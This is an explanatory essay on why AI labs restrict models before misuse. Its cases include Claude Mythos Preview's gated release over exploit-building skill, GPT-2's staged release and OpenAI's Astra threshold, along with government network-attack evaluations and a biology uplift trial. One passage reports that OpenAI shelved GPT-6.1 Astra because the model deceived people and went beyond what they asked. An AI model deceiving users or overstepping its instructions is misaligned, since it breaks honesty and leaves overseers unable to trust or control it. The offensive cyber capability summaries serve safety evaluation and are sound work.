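# Why AI labs restrict their own models before any misuse, and what the restriction signals

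## What it means to restrict a model before misuse

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work, according to the accompanying technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

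The company acted on a forecast of misuse, before anyone had reported an attack made with Mythos Preview. Other frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar decisions. OpenAI did so in 2019 with a text generator called GPT-2, and Google did in September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. Such a decision is an *anticipatory restriction*, a limit that a developer puts on access to a model or capability because it expects misuse, before anyone has documented an attack using that capability. The alternative is a *reactive response*, a limit, fix or ban that the developer imposes because of a documented incident.

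### How companies offer their models

A trained model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT. Programmers usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. In both cases the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can check who holds an account, refuse certain requests, and shut down the service if necessary. A company can also make a model open-weight by publishing its weights for anyone to download. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a short history of withheld models, in the years after GPT-2 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and ChatGPT as a public product, while Meta released its LLaMA models openly.

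A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward, because every download is a complete working copy. The developer cannot force updates on those copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can therefore restrict an open-weight model only before release. With a hosted model, the developer can still cut off access later, but this doesn't undo what a customer has already obtained. Anthropic can block a customer in an afternoon, but the customer keeps any attack program already copied out of the chat.

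After GPT-2, according to The Decoder, most of the industry settled on a middle course of testing a model, adding safeguards, and then releasing it. Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests, such as trained refusals, account checks and classifiers (programs that screen what users send and what the model returns). Anthropic departed from that course with Mythos Preview because it did not think its safeguards were ready. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the launch announcement, in which the company wrote that it still had to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

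One difficulty is that cybersecurity skill is dual-use, meaning it serves both defense and attack. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. People who maintain software look for vulnerabilities to repair them, and they often want an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Criminals want both too, and their requests can read the same as a maintainer's. A lab also cannot easily train a model for defense alone. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic never explicitly trained the model to build exploits. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

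### Three conditions

A restriction is anticipatory if the developer chose it, the reason is expected misuse, and nobody has yet documented an attack using that level of capability.

Anthropic was unusually free to choose whether to restrict Mythos Preview. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote for itself, ties stronger protections to measured levels of ability, but a footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from that policy. The law did not settle the matter either, at least outside Europe. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's briefing, describes release as broadly a matter for the companies' discretion, and adds that shareholders and competitors make restraint difficult. The exception is the European Union, whose AI Act puts obligations on general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Even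 a lab that restricts a model because its own policy requires it is arguably still choosing, since it wrote the policy and can rewrite it.

Expected misuse means harm that people would do with the model on purpose. The expectation can be quite vague. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what effects the model would have, whereas the feared harm from Mythos Preview was a flood of exploits for nearly all software. Anthropic's researchers were similarly specific afterwards. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those into a complete attack. Both decisions meet the condition of expected misuse, regardless of how good the evidence behind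 them was.

The condition about documented attacks has to refer to a level of capability, because people had been misusing AI models well before April 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. If "before misuse" meant before any misuse of AI, neither Mythos Preview nor any later model could meet the condition. Earlier models could help an intruder with many steps of an attack, but they almost never built a working exploit on their own, and Mythos Preview did so regularly.

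This reading depends heavily on the word "level", and a lab could abuse it. Every new model is the first to do something, so a company can always say its latest model is at a level nobody has yet misused. The claim is credible only if someone, preferably outside the company, can measure the jump. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a step up over previous frontier models in a field where performance was already rising fast. However, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) points out that a security company, Aisle, replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. If those models could do everything Mythos Preview does, the restriction withheld abilities that were already available. The two findings may well be compatible.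 The research group Epoch AI treats finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate abilities, and it calls Mythos Preview a major advance specifically in exploit development. The cheaper models could match Mythos Preview at finding flaws and still be much worse at exploiting them.

The qualifier "documented" is necessary because misuse can go undetected. Attackers do not publish their methods, so a restriction that seemed early may turn out to have followed an attack that nobody had noticed.

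### The forms a restriction takes

The most direct way to restrict a model is to withhold it. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, then released larger and larger versions until it put out the full model that November. Releasing a model in steps, with a review between them, is called staged release. A developer usually keeps using a model that it withholds from others. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it.

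Gated access admits only approved people or organisations. Anthropic chose this approach for Mythos Preview, which its web page for the partner programme, *Project Glasswing*, calls a "gated research preview". Partners use the model through Anthropic's API and three commercial cloud services, without receiving the weights. OpenAI kept GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public in the same month, as Schneier on Security notes. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about a TIME article, lists the biology model GPT-Rosalind alongside Claude Mythos among the models that companies have restricted over dual-use risks.

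A developer can also release a model but block some of what it does. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against questions about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on the same day the company offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Safeguards like these block access to an ability the model may still have, and the restriction fails if the safeguard does. Describing this as removing a capability, as people often do, is therefore a little misleading.

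Labs sometimes withhold knowledge. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so this case combines two forms of restriction. Withholding a finding is the form most familiar to security researchers, who routinely keep a flaw secret until the owner of the affected system has fixed it. Carlini and colleagues did this with the flaws Mythos Preview found, more than 99% of which had no patch when they wrote. For some of these flaws, they published a hash, a digital fingerprint of the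 withheld document, so that readers could later confirm that the researchers already had the document at that time.

### Restrictions made for other reasons

A model a company holds back looks much the same from outside, whatever the reason. Four kinds of decision resemble anticipatory restriction, but each fails at least one of its conditions.

A company may hold back a model because it behaves unreliably. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and went beyond what they had asked of it. The model did this unprompted, so the danger didn't depend on a malicious user.

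A company may restrict a model because it is short of computing power. When OpenAI launched an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it gave access to only a handful of business customers while it expanded capacity, and it soon paused new sign-ups to its $200-a-month plan because demand exceeded supply (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). OpenAI was rationing capacity, and nobody at the company presented the pause as anything else.

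Ordinary product delays can also limit access to a model. *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that European buyers of the same model also had no EU data zone, an arrangement for handling customers' data within the EU. This is closer to a missing feature than an actual delay, but it belongs with the unfinished translations and late paperwork that hold up all kinds of products.

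Restriction at a government's request is harder to separate from anticipatory restriction, because companies and officials talk to each other. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the government as coordinating to calm public fears. Yet the joint statement mentions no order to keep the methods secret and presents the restriction as the companies' own act. On that evidence, the restriction was anticipatory, though the government had a large say in it. It would not count as anticipatory if the government had given an order that the companies could not refuse.

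A rough way to tell why a company has limited a model is to ask what would lead it to lift the limit. More chips would end a capacity limit, and retraining might fix an unreliable model. A restriction meant to prevent misuse ends when safeguards improve, when defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit, or when a rival releases an equally capable model and the restriction no longer protects much.

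The test classifies restrictions by their reasons, and companies usually have several. The system card attributes the Mythos Preview decision "largely" to the model's cyber abilities, and Cheng and colleagues call exploit-building "one of our primary motivations". Both phrasings allow for other reasons. Anthropic also sells the restricted access, charging partners once their free credits run out. The restriction brings publicity too. Willison observes that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but concludes that the caution was probably warranted in this case. A company can enjoy the attention and still be right about the danger. A restriction should meet the definition if expected misuse would have led to it without the other reasons, though no outsider can rerun the decision to find out. If OpenAI had described limiting early GPT-6 Astra access to a handful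 of customers as a safety measure, few people outside the company could have shown otherwise.

Restricting a model before any misuse raises three questions. Is it sound practice to restrict a model based on a forecast, when the forecast may be wrong and the people denied access lose something useful? What can an outsider learn about a lab or its model from the restriction? Does acting early work better than responding to incidents after they happen?

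## What counts as evidence of danger before an attack

After an attack, investigators can study what the attackers did and how much a model helped them. A lab that restricts a model earlier has only test results, and it has to reason from those to a harm that hasn't happened. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. The model passes a test of a dangerous skill.
2. It has the same skill outside the test.
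3. Someone would use that skill to attack.
4. The attack would do more harm than existing tools already allow.

Doubts add up quickly in an argument like this. Suppose a lab is sure of its test result and gives each of the other three claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 50% each, it falls to about 13%. A lab might still restrict a model over a 13% chance of something terrible, but it should know that it is acting on a chance that low.

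### How each step can fail

A model can pass a security test by remembering the answers, because the internet text it was trained on may include published solutions. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI worried that this might explain GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. The company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026, and Astra still did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

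A low score can also mislead. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it too little computing time or poor tools, and a lab that trusts the result will release a model more capable than it realizes.

Even a genuine success on a test may not carry over to the real world, because test designers simplify. They leave out the security staff who would notice an intruder, or test only one part of a long job. In biology, they often ask questions about laboratory work without having anyone do it.

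No capability test can establish that someone would use the skill it measures. An attacker needs a motive, access to the model, and a reason to prefer it to something simpler, such as a stolen password. The best evidence about attackers comes from past crimes, which involved earlier models.

The comparison with existing tools is probably the easiest part of the evidence to forget. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A model may look dangerous compared with a web search but add almost nothing for someone who has last year's model or can hire a specialist.

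### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text by predicting one word after another, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. The company released a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1,558 million, on 5 November.

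In February, OpenAI had samples of GPT-2's writing and scores on standard language tests, but no good measurement of how readers would respond. In August, during the staged release, it reported that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had asked people to judge the credibility of news articles. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had periodically selected the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation operation, so the 72% reflects GPT-2 with a human editor. Its unselected output would presumably have done worse.

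OpenAI also looked at whether software could recognise machine-written text. It estimated that a useful detector would have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and found that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s in percentage terms. If a website has a million posts and 10,000 are machine-written, a detector that judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

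These studies made it plausible that GPT-2 could produce passable false news outside a laboratory. They didn't measure whether propagandists wanted it, or whether it would let them do more than they could with cheap human writers. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington came closer to that comparison when they found that a similar system, GROVER, could write articles that seemed more plausible than human-written propaganda, though a plausible article may still not reach or persuade anyone.

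Many machine-learning researchers objected to the restriction from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Critics also argued that OpenAI had described its method, so any well-funded group could repeat the work. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters.

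Those groups had not published a full-size model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, trained one with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it on 22 August. Anyone could download their version almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also published new credibility scores from Cornell, which were 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. On that measure, withholding only the largest version between August and November can't have prevented much misuse.

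The absence of observed misuse does not by itself show that OpenAI's caution was wrong, though *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls the concern overblown in hindsight. The restriction may have helped prevent misuse, since for most of those nine months people who wanted the full model couldn't get it. Misuse could also have gone unnoticed, because detectors worked badly.

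A lack of observed misuse is stronger evidence that a model is safe when people would probably have noticed misuse. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that GPT-2 was dangerous. If a dangerous GPT-2 had a 95% chance of leaving strong evidence by November, finding none lowers the estimate to about 5%. If that chance was only 40%, the estimate falls to about 38%.

OpenAI also had to decide based on what it knew in February. A lab that restricts ten models, each with a one-in-ten chance of enabling serious harm, should expect about nine of them to enable none. Those nine cases wouldn't show that restricting the models was either foolish or right. If the lab treats every year without serious harm as proof that its restrictions worked, it can't find out from those years whether its forecast was wrong.

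The years after November 2019 are more informative than the months when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model. Once anyone could download it, the restriction could no longer explain why no disaster followed. The absence of a disaster in those years is decent evidence that the harm was smaller than OpenAI had feared. Whether the delay was a mistake also depends on what was lost by waiting.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

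Anthropic had much more evidence. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages. The model built working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had built only two in several hundred attempts.

Understanding AI puts Mythos Preview's success rate at 72% and adds two caveats. Anthropic tested only one of Firefox's several layers of defence, so these exploits would not have let a website take over a visitor's computer. The successful exploits also relied mostly on the same two flaws, and when Anthropic tested with both fixed, the model generally achieved only partial success. The 181 successful attempts therefore represent far fewer than 181 distinct methods of attack, but they still show a very large difference between two models on the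 same task.

The scores on CyberGym, a standard test, were closer together. Testers describe an old flaw to the model, which must then make the affected program crash. A forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI later used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would reduce the gap from 16.5 points to about nine. It also suspects that the best models have essentially reached the test's ceiling, partly because some of its 1,507 flaws are described too vaguely to work from. If so, a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in score.

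Carlini and colleagues had run into the same problem, so they switched from standard tests to searching real software for unreported flaws, which a model can't have memorised. They also regularly run Anthropic's models against about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst failure from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

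To check that the model wasn't exaggerating its discoveries, Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of its reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. This is good evidence that the model's skill extends beyond artificial exercises, since people use this software. But the researchers worked in isolated copies of it, with no defender trying to stop them.

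### Simulated networks

A working exploit is only part of an intrusion. An attacker usually also has to move between machines, find what is valuable, and recover when something fails. The AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks to measure these skills. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

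Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access to them.

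The institute cautioned that it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Its test networks had no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, and they lacked common defensive tools. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. With only ten attempts, the three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval).

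The first tests may also have understated what the model could do. Results were still improving when Mythos Preview reached the institute's limit on computing, and it failed a second network, Cooling Tower, after getting stuck in a part that had little to do with the industrial equipment the network was meant to test. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tried a newer version of the model a month later. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since April, so anyone who took the first failure as a sign of safety would have been wrong about the model already in use.

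By the end of the year the institute had built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak route deliberately left for models to find, and it followed many ordinary defensive practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months.

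Two OpenAI models passed the test the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successes in completed attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | – |

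The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same help from the released versions. Testing a model without safeguards is the right way to judge whether it needs them.

Zero Energy addresses the criticism that earlier networks were easy targets with a planted way in, but not the criticism about defenders. It had automated protections but nobody monitoring it, so the result can't show whether either model could avoid detection or stay inside a live network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup error that gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The institute plans separate tests of breaking into a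 network and moving around inside it.

The newest models are close to certain to succeed against a simulated company with nobody defending it, but their results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside testing company Irregular, includes tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite, so the newest models may still fail against the hardest real targets.

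### Attackers and existing tools

OpenAI had to guess whether anyone would misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had examples of criminals already using weaker models. Besides the spying campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, Understanding AI cites a hacker who used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, and Russian hackers who used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls. Such people would probably use a better model if they could. Carlini and colleagues also found that coworkers with no formal security training could ask Mythos Preview for a serious exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning, which suggests that more people would be able to carry out attacks.

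It is harder to tell whether the model would add much to what attackers already had. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 shows progress within one company, but an attacker can choose any company's model. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

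Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives them some support, reporting that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks. Epoch AI replies that some of these comparisons used the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, and that in others both models scored too close to the maximum to tell them apart. Newer tests show a clear gap between the two models in building exploits.

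The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Aisle's work with small public models supports them, and so does a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one heavily audited program, but the result suggests that other models had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find there. The case for extra harm therefore depends mainly on exploits, where the evidence is strong.

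### Capability thresholds

Some labs try to do part of this reasoning in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a lab's own policy calls for stronger protections. A lab that sets a threshold has decided that people would misuse a model with that ability and that the damage would be serious. When it has a new model, it then only needs to determine whether the model has the ability. This makes it harder for the lab to invent an excuse for skipping the protections under commercial pressure, but it also fixes the lab's assumptions about attackers long before anyone can check them.

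The top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development.

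OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. It planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. The AI Security Institute later judged that its December results supported the rating.

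"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker finding than "has reached", and a lab's policy has to specify which one triggers the protections. Anthropic faced this question with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model would cross the threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

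Anthropic applied the stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests meant to stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, and determining whether a model needs it takes longer as the model nears the threshold. The company kept testing with the protections in place and could remove them later.

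Everyone could still use Opus 4, but Anthropic restricted what it would help with by adding classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material, initially only biological. Anthropic also strengthened security around the weights. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

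Anthropic called this a precaution and wrote that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the policy may have required it to do so. By the company's own account, the higher standard was mandatory for any model that it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and it had not determined this for Opus 4. Read literally, the rule required Anthropic to apply the higher standard when it was uncertain, which is sensible if tests are slow and the harm would be severe.

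The Mythos Preview decision, by contrast, was voluntary, and the policy had changed by then. A third-party summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, describes version 3.0 as relying less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

The policy did require Anthropic, when it released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, to publish an explanation of how the new model changed the analysis. Mythos Preview was such a model, and a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed the deadline. Understanding AI notes that an appendix also commits Anthropic to delaying a model with "significant capabilities" if no competitor has released one, until it has a strong argument for going ahead or loses its lead. That passage could have led to a similar delay, but Anthropic has not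 given it as the reason.

A voluntary decision can respond to a danger that the policy's writers did not foresee, but it leaves outsiders without a standard to check it against. They can ask whether Astra met OpenAI's published definition of Critical, as the AI Security Institute did. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not published a comparable definition of how good at hacking a Claude model would have to be before the company withheld it.

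### A trial with novices

The weapons threshold depends on whether a model would help someone with little training do work they otherwise couldn't. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Advice is easier to test than laboratory work, which for a long time few people had tested on any significant scale.

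*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

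The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI came to think less of the AI's help over the weeks.

This result seriously weakens any argument that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help just because the model scores well on a biology exam. Models of that period already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but the advantage largely disappeared in lab work. Kaplan's statement could still be true, because he was comparing Opus 4 with earlier models, while the trial compared AI with the internet. But the trial's comparison is closer to the one that matters for uplift.

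The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from AI, because only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to detect one. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at almost every stage, even when they didn't finish.

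Neither Anthropic nor its critics could use the trial to prove whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist or an organised group. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

Cybersecurity risks are easier to test than biological ones. Researchers can run a model against the same browser that criminals would attack, repeat the attempt hundreds of times and know within days whether it worked. No one can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so biologists use safer substitutes and human volunteers, which takes months. Hong and colleagues published their study in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic had to decide what to do with Opus 4.

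## The argument for acting before harm occurs

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it expected similar abilities to spread before long, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. The company could not hope to prevent misuse forever. It could only give defenders some time before attackers had an equally capable model. The argument for buying time this way has five premises:

1. Serious misuse of the model is likely enough to matter.
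2. The harm would be large or hard to reverse.
3. Restricting the model would prevent a real share of that harm.
4. The benefits that people lose in the meantime are smaller than the harm prevented.
5. No cheaper measure would do as well.

A lab that accepts all five should hold the model back, while a critic has to refute only one.

### Comparing the harm with the cost of delay

Most of the argument fits into a single comparison. A lab should hold a model back if

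p × s × H > B × T

Here p is the chance that open release enables serious attacks, H is the harm if it does, and s is the share of that harm that the delay prevents. B is the benefit people lose in each month of delay, and T is the number of months. The left side is the harm the lab can expect to prevent, and the right side is the total benefit people lose by waiting.

If p = 0.1, H = $20 billion, B = $200 million and T = 2 (all invented figures), the expected harm from immediate release is 0.1 × $20 billion, or $2 billion, and the delay costs $400 million. If s = 0.3, the delay prevents $600 million of expected harm, so the lab should hold back. If s = 0.1, it prevents only $200 million, so the lab should release the model. The harm prevented equals the cost of the delay at s = 0.2. Two people who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore disagree about releasing it, because they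 disagree about how much harm a delay would prevent.

The same figures can help determine when to end the restriction. Each extra month costs $200 million, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least another tenth of the $2 billion. Defenders will probably fix the worst flaws first, so later months are likely to prevent less than earlier ones.

The rule treats a 10% chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, which is why they buy insurance. A cautious society might therefore wait somewhat longer than the rule implies.

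### How likely and how bad

Critics can fairly object that labs are guessing at p. In the invented example with s = 0.3, holding back is the better choice only if p is above about 6.7%, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance of serious attacks from a 10% chance. Fear can also distort the guess. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes probability neglect, in which people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is.

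A lab that releases the model is also guessing, since release makes sense only if p is low. When H is large, even a small p can justify restriction. If the harm in the example were $200 billion, restriction would be justified if p exceeded 0.67%. Sunstein accepts this kind of reasoning and gives counterterrorism spending as an example. But a lab could justify any restriction by imagining a big enough disaster, so its estimate of H needs evidence as much as its estimate of p does.

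H may not be so large. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) argued that many of the harms people feared from AI, including misinformation and cybersecurity threats, resembled those they had feared from the internet. Societies lived through the internet's harms, and companies can patch software and restore lost data from backups.

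Fixing a software flaw takes time and does not recover stolen secrets. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theory model of AI release, cites an average of about 63 days for the software sector to fix a flaw. Until then, an attacker with a working exploit can keep using it against anyone still exposed. The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and for biological weapons, because a pathogen can spread on its own. It is weaker for a hosted model, since the developer can cut off access after the first attack.

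### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction may hold back the wrong people. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency or a rich criminal group can still get a comparable model by stealing the weights, training its own model on the outputs of the hosted one, buying access through an intermediary, or using a similar model from another country. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software usually can't do any of this.

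Commey compares two groups that find a substitute for the restricted model at different average speeds. With illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders. Immediate release would have given access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, the restriction harms defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

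There are two good replies. The first is that many potential attackers are unsophisticated. They would attack only if it were easy, and they have almost no other route to a comparable model, so a restriction withholds nearly all the extra ability that release would give them. The value of s depends on how much of the feared harm would come from such people. The second is that a lab can give selected defenders the model early, as Anthropic did, so that the restriction delays fewer defenders.

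Landolt and colleagues explain why early access might matter so much. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for people to install it. Because the defender has more steps, a model that speeds up every step may still help the attacker more. They estimated each side's chance of completing a step in a given week with different models. For a single flaw, their estimates imply these average times:

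| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

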